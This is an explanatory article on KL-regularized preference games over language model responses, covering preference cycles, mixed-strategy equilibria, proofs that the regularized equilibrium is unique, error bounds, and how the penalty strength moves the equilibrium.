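# KL-regularized preference games and mixed-strategy equilibria over language model responses

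## What is a preference game over a language model's responses?

A preference game is a two-player game in which the moves are a language model's possible responses to a prompt. Each player picks a model, both models answer the same prompt, and each player's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its answer to the other player's. Researchers use the game to define the goal of training as a model that no competitor beats more than half the time. They usually add a penalty that grows with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of either player's model from a fixed reference model.

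The more common way to train on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show people pairs of responses, record their choices, fit a reward model that assigns a score to any single response, and train the language model to produce responses that score highly. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) kept the pairwise comparisons but dropped the scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues, earlier in 2023, with the first version of this learning problem.

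### Policies and preferences

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For a given prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete responses. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy, written π. If π(y) = 0.02, the model returns exactly the response y in about 2 of every 100 runs on that prompt. Real models spread their probability over a huge number of responses, but two or three are enough to show how the game works.

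The game also needs a preference function, P(y ≻ y'), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y'. P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) sum to one, and a response compared with itself scores one half. A value of 0.8 can mean either that 80% of people always prefer y and the rest never do, or that everyone is torn and picks y 80% of the time.

Developers can't ask people to compare every pair of responses, so they train a second model to estimate P. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model prompted to choose between two responses, then fitting it to human comparisons by supervised learning. This preference model takes both responses as input together.

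### How consistent people produce a cycle

Suppose three people each rank three responses, A, B and C.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | A | B | C |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three people rank responses A, B and C from best to worst. Person 1 ranks them A, B, C, person 2 ranks them B, C, A, and person 3 ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If one of them, chosen at random, judges each comparison, then P(A ≻ B), P(B ≻ C) and P(C ≻ A) all equal 2/3. The three responses form a preference cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Munos and colleagues use this example to show that a population's preferences can be cyclic even when no individual's are. This is possible because a different pair of people makes up each majority, so the majorities don't have to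 be consistent with one another. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox. No reward model can reproduce a cycle, because A's score would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's.

A cycle can arise without the table's symmetry. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and a population can be described by the share of people who hold each ranking. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, drew these shares at random and found a cycle in about 6% of the resulting populations. Cycles could be more or less common in real populations.

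Usiskin (1964), in *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox*, asked how large the majorities in a cycle can be. If each person can rank three responses from best to worst, their ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". The probabilities that a randomly chosen person agrees with each statement therefore sum to at most 2, so if all three are equal, each is at most 2/3.

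In a stronger cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8. These probabilities sum to 2.4, so no population of people with consistent rankings could produce them. If each person has a settled choice on each pair, at least 40% of them must have cyclic preferences themselves. Psychologists have long studied whether individuals choose this way, and *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence suggesting that some do. A learned preference model can also output such probabilities, because nothing in its form ties its output on one pair to its outputs on the others. The 0.8 cycle has larger margins than the 2/3 cycle, but the game has the same solution in both.

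### The game without a penalty

Let one player choose policy π and the other choose π'. Each policy produces a response at random, and the first player's payoff is the average of P over the two draws:

P(π ≻ π') = Σ π(y) π'(y') P(y ≻ y'), summed over all pairs of responses.

The second player gets 1 − P(π ≻ π'). The two payoffs always add up to one, so the game is constant-sum. It is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same policies under the same rules.

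A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Symmetry fixes what an equilibrium is worth. Any policy scores exactly one half against a copy of itself, so no policy can promise more than one half against every opponent. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that some policy does promise one half, provided that players may randomize. Call it π*. Then

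P(π* ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 for every policy π'.

If both players use π*, they are in equilibrium, and every equilibrium policy of this game has the same guarantee. The game has no KL penalty yet, so π* is an unregularized equilibrium. Researchers in other fields call it a von Neumann winner or, in voting theory, a maximal lottery.

The 0.8 cycle shows why randomization matters. Each entry in the table is the probability that the row response beats the column response.

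| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If a model always gives the same response, an opponent can beat it 80% of the time, because A loses to C, B loses to A, and C loses to B at that rate.

If the model answers A, B or C with probability 1/3 each, an opponent who always plays A wins with probability (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.5. The rows for B and C contain the same three numbers, so always playing B or C also wins with probability 0.5. Any mixture of the three does too, because its win probability is an average of theirs. So no opponent can beat this uniform policy more than half the time. The uniform policy is a mixed strategy, which is a policy that gives positive probability to more than one response. A policy that always gives the same response is a pure strategy.

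No other policy has this property in the 0.8 cycle. Against a policy π, the three possible replies win with these probabilities:

- A wins with probability 0.5 + 0.3(π(B) − π(C)).
- B wins with probability 0.5 + 0.3(π(C) − π(A)).
- C wins with probability 0.5 + 0.3(π(A) − π(B)).

The three differences in brackets sum to zero. Unless all three are zero, at least one is positive, and the opponent can win more than half the time by giving the corresponding reply. They are all zero only when π is uniform. A model that answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 loses to C 56% of the time. In game theory, a model's exploitability is the best opposing response's win rate minus one half. It is 0.06 for this model and 0.3 for one that always answers A.

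The equilibrium guarantees that no opponent can beat the uniform policy more than half the time, but the policy doesn't take advantage of a predictable opponent. Against an opponent known to answer A every time, it still wins only half the time, while a model that always answers C wins 80%.

### When one response is enough

Many preference functions require no randomization because they have a Condorcet winner, a response D that a majority prefers to each other response. A model that always answers D wins more than half the time against any other fixed response and exactly half the time against itself, so it satisfies the equilibrium guarantee. It is the only policy that does, because any policy that sometimes gives another answer loses to D more often than it wins on those occasions and only ties when it answers D.

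Liu and colleagues also prove the converse when no two responses are exactly tied, so in that case the game has a pure-strategy equilibrium if and only if a Condorcet winner exists. A pure equilibrium response must win at least half the time against every rival. Without ties, it must win more than half the time, which makes it a Condorcet winner. If there are only two responses and they aren't tied, no mixture is needed because one of them has the majority.

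A preference game can contain a cycle and still have an equilibrium that puts all its weight on one response. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses. The first three form a cycle, with winning probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.54. The fourth beats them with probabilities of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51, so the equilibrium puts all its weight on the fourth. The size of these margins doesn't affect the result. A response that 51% of people prefer to each alternative gets all the weight, just as a response with 99% support would.

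Policies can also form a cycle when the responses themselves have a clear order. In an example from Munos and colleagues, the responses are the whole numbers from 1 to 9, and the larger number always wins. One policy picks evenly from 2, 4 and 9, a second from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. But a player who can choose any policy would do best by always answering 9, so a cycle among a few trained models does not prove that the best policy is a mixture.

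How often a Condorcet winner exists depends on how people disagree. Liu and colleagues study people who draw their rankings independently at random, from a distribution that may favor some responses over others within fixed limits. With three people, as the number of responses grows, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as one over the square root of that number, and the probability of a cycle among the responses approaches one. This result depends heavily on the fixed limits. They rule out a response that stays strongly favored over all the others as more are added, as a correct answer to a factual question might, so the theorem fits prompts that ask for opinions better than prompts that have a right answer.

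### The penalty and the reference policy

The penalized game needs a measure of how far a policy has moved. For a policy π and a reference policy μ, the KL divergence is

KL(π, μ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)), summed over all responses.

The KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses probability 0.5, and training shifts them to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Putting all the probability on one response raises it to log 2, about 0.69 nats. The order of the distributions matters, and swapping them in the first example gives about 0.51 nats. The divergence is infinite if π gives any probability to a response that μ would never produce, so the penalty confines both players to responses the reference model could produce.

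The divergence between two models grows large over whole responses because differences add up token by token. Ye and colleagues calculated an average divergence of 456.4 between two of Google's Gemma chat models, one with about 7 billion parameters and one with about 2 billion.

The game with a penalty has the payoff

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π', μ).

The coefficient τ sets the strength of the penalty, in units of win probability per nat. Each player's penalty for its distance from μ lowers its own payoff and raises its opponent's by the same amount, which keeps the game constant-sum. A player cannot control its opponent's penalty, so that penalty does not affect its choice.

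In the two-response example, suppose people prefer the first response to the second with probability 0.8. If the opponent stays at the reference policy, which gives each response probability 0.5, a player that shifts to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 raises its win probability from 0.50 to 0.62. The KL penalty for this shift is 0.037 at τ = 0.1, which is less than the gain of 0.12, but it rises to 0.18 at τ = 0.5, which is more than the gain.

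An equilibrium of the penalized game is called a regularized equilibrium, and Munos and colleagues prove that there is exactly one. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same construction but writes β for τ and calls the solution a quantal response equilibrium, a term from economics.

Munos and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the players near a reference policy μ. First, a preference model learns from comparisons between responses that some earlier policy generated, so it estimates P most accurately for responses of that kind. Choosing that policy as μ keeps the players' responses close to those for which the estimates are good. Second, developers may have a policy they know to be safe and want the trained model to stay close to it.

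Ye and colleagues describe the preference model as only "locally" accurate, meaning that it is reliable on responses that resemble its training data but often poor on others. Optimizing hard against the model steers the policy toward responses whose win probability it overestimates, so real people prefer the trained policy's responses less often than the model predicts. Fresh human feedback during training does not fully solve the problem, because the people giving it may be unrepresentative, hurried or mistaken. On this view, τ reflects how much developers distrust their estimate of P. Ye and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the policy random, as generative models ordinarily are, whereas without the penalty it might always give the same response.

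If P were known perfectly, the argument from accuracy would no longer apply, but the argument from caution still would. The argument from caution is only as good as the reference. KL divergence measures changes in probability regardless of what the responses contain, so a small change in the distribution can still make a very rare harmful response more common.

The penalty also alters the guarantee. Writing π* now for the regularized equilibrium, the condition P_τ(π* ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 rearranges to

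P(π* ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π*, μ) − τ KL(π', μ).

When π' equals μ, the last term is zero, so the regularized equilibrium π* beats the reference model with probability at least 1/2 plus its KL penalty. An opponent farther from μ than π* may win more than half the time, but its win rate can exceed 1/2 by at most τ times the difference between their KL divergences from μ. For example, if τ is 0.05, π* is 0.5 nats from μ and the opponent is 2 nats from μ, the opponent can win at most 57.5% of comparisons.

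## Does the regularized game have exactly one equilibrium?

The regularized game has exactly one equilibrium if τ is positive, P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) sum to one for every pair, and the players can choose any distribution over the responses that μ can produce. The proof starts from an equation that relates each response's equilibrium probability to its win rate. In practice, a learned preference model can violate the second condition and a neural network can violate the third.

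### The fixed-point equation

In the regularized game, each player's payoff is its win probability minus its own KL penalty plus its opponent's. Hold the opponent's policy π' fixed, and write P(y ≻ π') for the probability that y beats a response drawn from π'. The opponent's penalty is then a constant, so the player maximizes

Σ π(y) P(y ≻ π') − τ KL(π, μ).

The solution is the policy

b(y) = μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π')/τ) / Z,

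where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, take the logarithm of b and solve for the win rate, which gives P(y ≻ π') = τ log(b(y)/μ(y)) + τ log Z. Putting this into the player's objective turns it into τ log Z − τ KL(π, b). KL divergence is zero when its two arguments are equal and positive otherwise, so b is the best reply to π' and there is no other.

If both players use the same policy π in equilibrium, then π must be the best reply to itself:

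π(y) = μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) / Z.

This is a fixed-point equation. It doesn't give π directly, because the win rates on the right depend on π too.

The constant Z has a simple value at the fixed point. Take the logarithm of both sides and average over responses drawn from π. The average of log(π(y)/μ(y)) is KL(π, μ), and the average of P(y ≻ π) is P(π ≻ π), which is one half. So log Z = 1/(2τ) − KL(π, μ), and the equation becomes

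log(π(y)/μ(y)) = (P(y ≻ π) − 1/2)/τ + KL(π, μ).

A response therefore keeps its reference probability if its win rate against the equilibrium is 1/2 − τ KL(π, μ). It gains probability if its win rate is higher and loses it if lower. The KL term is the same for every response, so it cancels in the odds between two responses. Their odds under π are their odds under μ multiplied by exp(Δ/τ), where Δ is the difference in their win rates. At τ = 0.1, a win-rate advantage of 10 percentage points multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

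With two responses, the equation has an explicit solution. In the earlier example, the preference for the first response is 0.8 and μ is uniform. Against any opponent, the first response's win rate is 0.3 higher than the second's, so the equilibrium odds are exp(0.3/τ) to one. At τ = 0.1, the odds are about 20 to one and the first response gets probability 0.953. The second response wins only 21% of the time against this policy but still gets probability 0.047, whereas it would get zero without the penalty.

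### Why an equilibrium exists

Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers payoffs that are linear in each player's probabilities. The KL terms are not linear, so Munos and colleagues use a more general version that Maurice Sion proved in 1958. Sion's theorem requires a payoff that is concave in the first player's policy and convex in the second's. P(π ≻ π') is linear in each policy, and KL divergence is convex, so subtracting the first player's penalty makes the payoff concave in π and adding the second player's makes it convex in π'. The set of policies must also be convex, and it is, because a mixture of two probability distributions is a probability distribution. If responses have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and the set of policies is also closed and bounded.

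The theorem then implies that the highest payoff the first player can guarantee itself, v, equals the lowest payoff to which the second player can limit it. Because the game is symmetric and its payoffs sum to one, that lowest payoff is 1 − v, so v must be one half. A policy that guarantees one half is an equilibrium when both players use it, because each then gets exactly one half and neither can get more against it.

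### Why there is only one

Suppose that two policies, π₁ and π₂, both satisfy the fixed-point equation, with constants Z₁ and Z₂. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives, for every response y,

log π₁(y) − log π₂(y) = (P(y ≻ π₁) − P(y ≻ π₂))/τ − log Z₁ + log Z₂.

Multiply both sides by π₁(y) − π₂(y) and sum over all responses. The left side becomes KL(π₁, π₂) + KL(π₂, π₁). On the right, the constants vanish, because π₁ and π₂ each sum to one and their difference sums to zero. If P is the matrix of preference probabilities, the result is

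KL(π₁, π₂) + KL(π₂, π₁) = (π₁ − π₂)ᵀ P (π₁ − π₂)/τ.

Multiplying out the right side gives

(P(π₁ ≻ π₁) − P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − P(π₂ ≻ π₁) + P(π₂ ≻ π₂))/τ.

The first and last terms are one half each, and the middle two sum to one, so the total is zero. In matrix terms, P minus one half is antisymmetric. It changes sign when you swap the two responses, so each pair of responses cancels against the same pair in reverse order. Neither KL divergence can be negative, so if they sum to zero, both are zero, and π₁ and π₂ are the same policy.

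The remaining case is an equilibrium in which the players use different policies, a and b. Either player could get one half by copying the other, so in equilibrium each must get exactly one half, and neither a nor b can lose to any opponent in the regularized game. It is therefore also an equilibrium for both players to use a, or for both to use b. Both policies then satisfy the fixed-point equation, which has only one solution, so a equals b.

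Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness using a condition that J. B. Rosen published in 1965 for games with concave payoffs, rather than the fixed-point equation. They treat the two players' policies as one combined object, and the condition concerns how each player's incentives change between two such pairs of policies. The preference terms cancel as they do above, leaving −τ times the sum of four KL divergences, two for each player. That sum is zero only if the pairs are identical, so the proof also covers pairs in which the two players' policies differ. Ye and colleagues take this result as given and add an argument that the two players' policies are the same at equilibrium. If (a, b) is an equilibrium, then by symmetry so is (b, a), and since there is only one equilibrium, a and b must be equal.

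Ye and colleagues also show that the equilibrium can be found one prompt at a time. Training averages the payoff over many prompts, but a player can change its distribution on one prompt without changing it on the others. An equilibrium of the averaged game is therefore an equilibrium on every prompt that has positive probability, since a player who could do better on one of those prompts could raise its average payoff.

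### Several equilibria without the penalty

Setting τ to zero removes the KL terms from the proof, so it no longer guarantees uniqueness. If people are evenly split between two responses, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium of the unregularized game, because every policy wins half the time against every other. With any positive penalty, the only equilibrium is μ, since moving away from it incurs a penalty without raising the win rate.

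The unregularized game can have several equilibria even when no two responses tie. In the following game, A, B and C form a cycle, and D beats A but loses to B and C. Each entry is the probability that the row response beats the column response.

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

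Every response has a win rate of exactly 0.5 against a policy that gives A, B and C probability 1/3 each, and also against one that gives A, B and D probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Both policies are equilibria of the unregularized game, and so is any mixture of them. Two developers could therefore each solve that game correctly and end up with different models, one that never gives D and one that never gives C. In the regularized game, developers who use the same τ and μ have the same target equilibrium. For τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference, it gives A, B, C and D probabilities of about 0.19, 0.34, 0.27 and 0.20.

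### The quantal response equilibrium

Economists had studied nearly the same equation for decades. In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the quantal response equilibrium to describe people who make mistakes, but make serious ones less often than minor ones. In its logit version, a player picks each option with probability proportional to exp(λu), where u is the option's expected payoff against an opponent who chooses in the same way. A player with a large λ rarely makes mistakes.

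With λ = 1/τ and the win rate as the payoff, the logit quantal response equilibrium satisfies the fixed-point equation for a uniform μ. A non-uniform μ has the same effect as adding τ log μ(y) to the payoff of each response y, so the regularized equilibrium is still a logit quantal response equilibrium, but with adjusted payoffs. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* states the equation in terms of logits, the unnormalized log-probabilities that a language model turns into a distribution. The equilibrium logits are the reference logits plus each response's win rate divided by τ. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the distribution unchanged, so the unique equilibrium policy corresponds to many sets of logits.

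The two literatures interpret the randomness differently. McKelvey and Palfrey's λ is an estimate of how precisely people choose, while developers set τ, and a model that follows the regularized equilibrium maximizes its payoff exactly. The uniqueness proof also doesn't cover every game that economists study, because the preference terms no longer cancel when players gain by coordinating. Such a game can have several logit quantal response equilibria.

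### How errors in P move the equilibrium

Developers compute the equilibrium from an estimate of P, so they need to know how far an error in the estimate can move it. Without the penalty, a tiny error can switch the equilibrium from one response to another. If people prefer the first of two responses with probability 0.501, the unregularized equilibrium puts all its probability on the first, and at 0.499 it puts all its probability on the second. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the same change lowers the first response's probability only from 0.5025 to 0.4975.

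The uniqueness proof extends to a general bound. Suppose the estimate P̂ is within ε of P on every pair of responses, and let π and π̂ be the equilibria for P and P̂. Measure the distance between them by the total absolute difference in probability,

D = Σ |π(y) − π̂(y)|.

Subtracting the two fixed-point equations as before gives

KL(π, π̂) + KL(π̂, π) = Σ (π(y) − π̂(y)) (P(y ≻ π) − P̂(y ≻ π̂))/τ.

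Now split the difference in win rates into two parts. The part due to the change of opponent, P(y ≻ π) − P(y ≻ π̂), contributes zero, by the same cancellation as in the uniqueness proof. The part due to the error, P(y ≻ π̂) − P̂(y ≻ π̂), is at most ε in size for each response, so it contributes at most εD/τ. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that each KL divergence on the left is at least D²/2. Together, these give D² ≤ εD/τ, and therefore

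D ≤ ε/τ.

If the estimate is within 0.02 everywhere and τ is 0.1, D is at most 0.2, so at most a tenth of the probability moves from some responses to others. Doubling τ halves the effect that a given error can have, which makes the case for a penalty under an uncertain P more precise. But D can never exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below 2τ. The bound also requires the estimate to be accurate on every pair of responses that μ can produce, including rare pairs for which the preference model may have had little training data.

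The loss in payoff is smaller than one might expect from the shift in probability. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) study preference functions that depend on a list of numerical features for each response. They prove that when an equilibrium policy is computed from an estimate, its payoff against its strongest opponent in the regularized game falls below one half by at most a constant times the square of the estimation error.

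A similar bound holds for the KL penalty without any assumption about features, provided that P̂ also sums to one on each pair. Under the estimated preferences, an opponent that switches from π̂ to another policy π' loses τ KL(π', π̂), because π̂ is the best reply to itself. If x is the total absolute difference between π' and π̂, this loss is at least τx²/2. The error in P̂ can raise the opponent's gain from switching by at most εx. The net gain is therefore at most εx − τx²/2, which never exceeds ε²/(2τ). With ε = 0.02 and τ = 0.1, this limit is 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points of win probability.

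### Where uniqueness fails

For any two responses, the real probabilities that each is preferred to the other sum to one by definition, but a learned model's scores may not. For example, a language model that picks between two numbered answers may favor one because of its position, so the probability it assigns to each answer can change when their order is swapped.

Consider a preference model that gives 0.3 when it scores response 1 against response 2, gives 0.3 again when it scores response 2 against response 1, and gives 0.5 when the two responses are identical. In self-play, a policy trains against a copy of itself. Here each response scores better against itself than the other response does, so the policy gains by matching its opponent, and the game becomes one of coordination. Let μ be uniform and let p be the probability of response 1. The fixed-point equation becomes

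log(p/(1 − p)) = 0.2(2p − 1)/τ.

The value p = 0.5 is always a solution, and it is the only one if τ is 0.1 or more. If τ is below 0.1, there are two more, one on each side of 0.5. At τ = 0.05, the three solutions are approximately 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98. A policy could therefore settle on giving either response almost every time, even though the scores are symmetric between the two.

How far the scores can stray before this happens depends on τ. Suppose the two scores for every pair sum to within δ of one, and let D now be the distance between two solutions. The right side of the uniqueness identity is then at most δD²/(2τ) instead of zero, and the left side is at least D² by Pinsker's inequality. The solution is therefore unique if τ is greater than δ/2. In the example, δ is 0.4, so this condition guarantees a single solution when τ is above 0.2, although some smaller values of τ also give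 a single solution.

Developers can avoid the problem by scoring each pair in both orders and averaging P(y ≻ y') with 1 − P(y' ≻ y). The averaged scores for the two orders always sum to one. In the example, the two responses then tie, and the even split is the only equilibrium. Lee and colleagues define their preference function so that its scores already sum to one, so no averaging is needed.

The condition that players may choose any distribution can fail when the policies are neural networks. Mixing two policies always gives another policy, but averaging the parameters of two networks generally does not produce that mixture, and there may be no network of the same size that does. The payoff also need not be concave in the parameters. If players can choose only the policies that a particular network can represent, the game may have several equilibria or none.

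Small examples show that a restricted game can have more than one equilibrium or none. Take two tied responses and a uniform reference, and suppose the network can represent only the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The two policies tie and incur the same penalty, so both are equilibria of the restricted game, although the full game's only equilibrium is the even split. Now take the 0.8 cycle among A, B and C with a uniform reference, and suppose the network must give the same response every time. All three policies incur the same penalty and each loses to another, so the restricted game has no equilibrium unless the players can randomize over networks. Large language models are far more flexible than these networks, but they use the same parameters for every prompt. A change that improves the policy on one prompt may alter it on others, so the argument that separates the game by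 prompt no longer applies exactly.

The equilibrium is also unique only among policies restricted to responses that μ can produce, so any other response gets probability zero even if everyone would prefer it. Responses that are very unlikely under μ also stay very unlikely. The win rate in the fixed-point equation is at most one and Z is at least one, so a response's equilibrium probability is at most exp(1/τ) times its probability under μ. That factor is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1, so a response that the reference model would produce once in a trillion runs remains very rare.

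### Other penalties

Some penalties other than KL divergence also give a unique equilibrium. In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) replace KL with a general convex penalty R(π, μ) and state that the resulting game has exactly one equilibrium. Their proof cites convexity and Sion's minimax theorem, which establish only that an equilibrium exists. For example, a penalty that is always zero is convex, but it leaves many equilibria when responses are tied.

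The regularized game has at most one equilibrium because the penalty is strictly convex, which means that the penalty of a mixture of two different policies is always lower than the corresponding average of their penalties. Suppose two different policies both guaranteed one half in the regularized game. Against any opponent, their even mixture would win at the average of their two rates, but its penalty would be lower than the average of theirs, so it would get more than one half. That is impossible, because any policy gets exactly one half against itself.

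Tang and colleagues also test the forward KL divergence, KL(μ, π), which swaps the two policies. They note that it violates an assumption in their proof that training converges. The equilibrium is still unique when μ gives every response positive probability, because the forward KL is then strictly convex. In their experiments, a stronger forward KL penalty made responses shorter. A weighted sum of the two KL divergences satisfies their assumption and keeps some of the shortening effect.

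The exponential form of the solution is specific to the original KL penalty. With the forward KL penalty, for example, the equilibrium satisfies

π(y) = τ μ(y)/(c − P(y ≻ π)),

where c is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Lee and colleagues' squared-error bound holds for any strongly convex penalty, a class in which the curvature never falls below a fixed positive level. Some of the penalties they list, such as those based on Tsallis entropy, can favor policies that give many responses probability zero, whereas the KL penalty leaves every response that μ can produce with some chance.

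*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* departs further by changing how players value wins. It replaces the average win rate with a risk measure, so a player can give extra weight to the comparisons in which it does worst. The payoff is then nonlinear in the win probabilities. The paper recovers a form of the constant-sum property and uses it to show that both players have the same equilibrium policy. Its proof that the game is strongly monotone, a stronger form of Rosen's condition, requires the penalty to exceed twice a constant set by the risk measure. With ordinary averages, any positive τ is enough.

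## How does the strength of the penalty shift the equilibrium?

A strong penalty keeps the regularized equilibrium close to the reference policy μ. As the penalty strength τ falls toward zero, the equilibrium approaches a solution of the game without a penalty. Along the way, a response can gain probability and then lose some of it, and only the total divergence from μ is sure never to decrease.

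Researchers use a wide range of values for the penalty strength, τ. For text summarization, Munos and colleagues tried four values from 0.005 to 0.02 and settled on 0.008. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) covers values from 0.001 to 0.1 in experiments on continuing film reviews.

### Two responses

With two responses, the effect of τ has an exact formula. Let p be the probability that people prefer the first response to the second. If the opponent gives the first response with probability q, the two win rates are q/2 + p(1 − q) and (1 − p)q + (1 − q)/2. Their difference is p − 1/2 for every q, so the fixed-point equation becomes

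log(π(1)/π(2)) = log(μ(1)/μ(2)) + (p − 1/2)/τ.

The equilibrium log-odds are the reference log-odds plus a term for people's preferences, and τ sets the size of that term.

Suppose 60% of people prefer the first response, but the reference model gives it a probability of only 0.1. The equilibrium log-odds are the reference log-odds, log(0.1/0.9) or about −2.20, plus a preference term of 0.1/τ. At τ = 0.1, the first response has an equilibrium probability of 0.23. This rises to 0.45 at τ = 0.05 and 0.94 at τ = 0.02. It passes one half only when τ is below about 0.0455, where 0.1/τ exceeds 2.20.

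The first response is the Condorcet winner here, and without a penalty it would get all the probability. When τ is above 0.0455, the equilibrium gives the other response more than half the probability. So the regularized equilibrium need not favor a Condorcet winner. But if the reference μ gives the Condorcet winner at least half the probability, the equilibrium gives it more than half at every τ.

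Unlike in the unregularized game, the size of the majority also matters. With the same reference, a response that 90% of people prefer exceeds a probability of one half once τ is below 0.18, but a response that 51% prefer needs τ below about 0.0046. Even at the smallest τ that Munos and colleagues tried, the response preferred by 51% would have a probability of 0.45.

The formula also applies to a group of responses that people judge alike. Those responses have the same win rate, so summing the fixed-point equation over the group gives the same equation for the group's total probability. The "first response" can therefore stand for every wording of the same answer, if people don't care about the wording.

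### A cycle with a skewed reference

In the 0.8 cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a uniform μ makes the equilibrium uniform at every τ, because each response wins half the time against a uniform mix. If μ instead gives A probability 0.8 and B and C 0.1 each, solving the fixed-point equation numerically gives the following equilibria. Some rows don't sum exactly to one because of rounding.

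| τ | A | B | C | C's win rate against the equilibrium | Equilibrium's win rate against μ | Divergence from μ (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.793 | 0.082 | 0.124 | 71.3% | 50.9% | 0.004 |
| 0.3 | 0.731 | 0.062 | 0.206 | 70.1% | 53.0% | 0.054 |
| 0.1 | 0.472 | 0.118 | 0.410 | 60.6% | 56.1% | 0.349 |
| 0.03 | 0.347 | 0.260 | 0.393 | 52.6% | 52.8% | 0.496 |
| 0.01 | 0.335 | 0.310 | 0.356 | 50.8% | 51.0% | 0.509 |
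| Limit at 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 50% | 50% | 0.511 |

B and C start with the same reference probability but move in opposite directions at first. When τ is large, the opponent mostly answers A. C beats A, so C has the highest win rate and gains probability, while B loses to A and becomes rarer.

As τ falls further, A becomes rarer because it loses to C, and C's win rate drops because it has fewer A's to beat. B's win rate recovers because B beats C. It equals 0.5 + 0.3(π(C) − π(A)), which passes one half when C becomes more common than A, at a τ of about 0.08. C reaches its highest probability, about 0.43, near τ = 0.07. Below that value, B regains probability, partly from C, and all three probabilities approach 1/3.

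C is the best reply to the equilibrium in every table row above the limit. Its win rate against these equilibria falls from 71% to 51% as τ falls from 1 to 0.01, so weaker penalties make the model less exploitable.

The equilibrium's own win rate against the reference, by contrast, peaks at about 56% near τ = 0.1. It then falls back toward 50% as the equilibrium approaches the uniform policy, which ties with every policy in this cycle, including μ. A developer who chose τ by testing each trained model against the reference model would therefore pick a value near 0.1, where an opponent that always answers C beats the trained model 61% of the time.

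### How far the equilibrium moves from the reference

The general results come from one inequality. Write π_τ for the regularized equilibrium at penalty strength τ, and K_τ for its divergence KL(π_τ, μ). In this notation, the equilibrium's guarantee against any policy π' is

P(π_τ ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 + τK_τ − τ KL(π', μ).

Suppose that σ is a weaker penalty than τ. Apply the inequality to π_σ with π_τ as its opponent, and then to π_τ with π_σ as its opponent:

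P(π_σ ≻ π_τ) ≥ 1/2 + σ(K_σ − K_τ)

P(π_τ ≻ π_σ) ≥ 1/2 + τ(K_τ − K_σ).

The two win rates on the left sum to one, so adding the inequalities gives 0 ≥ (σ − τ)(K_σ − K_τ). Since σ is smaller than τ, K_σ must be at least K_τ. The divergence from the reference therefore never rises as the penalty gets stronger, regardless of how the individual probabilities change.

Against μ itself, the guarantee is a win rate of at least 1/2 + τK_τ, and the fixed-point equation gives the exact amount. Take its logarithmic form and average over responses drawn from μ. The result rearranges to

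P(π_τ ≻ μ) = 1/2 + τ(KL(π_τ, μ) + KL(μ, π_τ)).

The equilibrium therefore beats the reference more than half the time unless the two are the same policy. In the skewed cycle at τ = 0.1, the two divergences are 0.349 and 0.265 nats. Their sum times τ is 0.061, and adding this to one half gives the 56.1% in the table.

A win rate can't exceed one, so 1/2 + τK_τ can't either, which limits the divergence:

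K_τ ≤ 1/(2τ).

A player that switches from π_τ to μ avoids its whole penalty, τK_τ. It loses at most one half in win probability, because π_τ wins only half the time against a copy of itself. If the penalty were larger than one half, the player would do better by switching, and π_τ would not be an equilibrium. K_τ is therefore at most 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.008 this limit is 62.5 nats, well below the 456 nats between the two Gemma chat models that Ye and colleagues compared.

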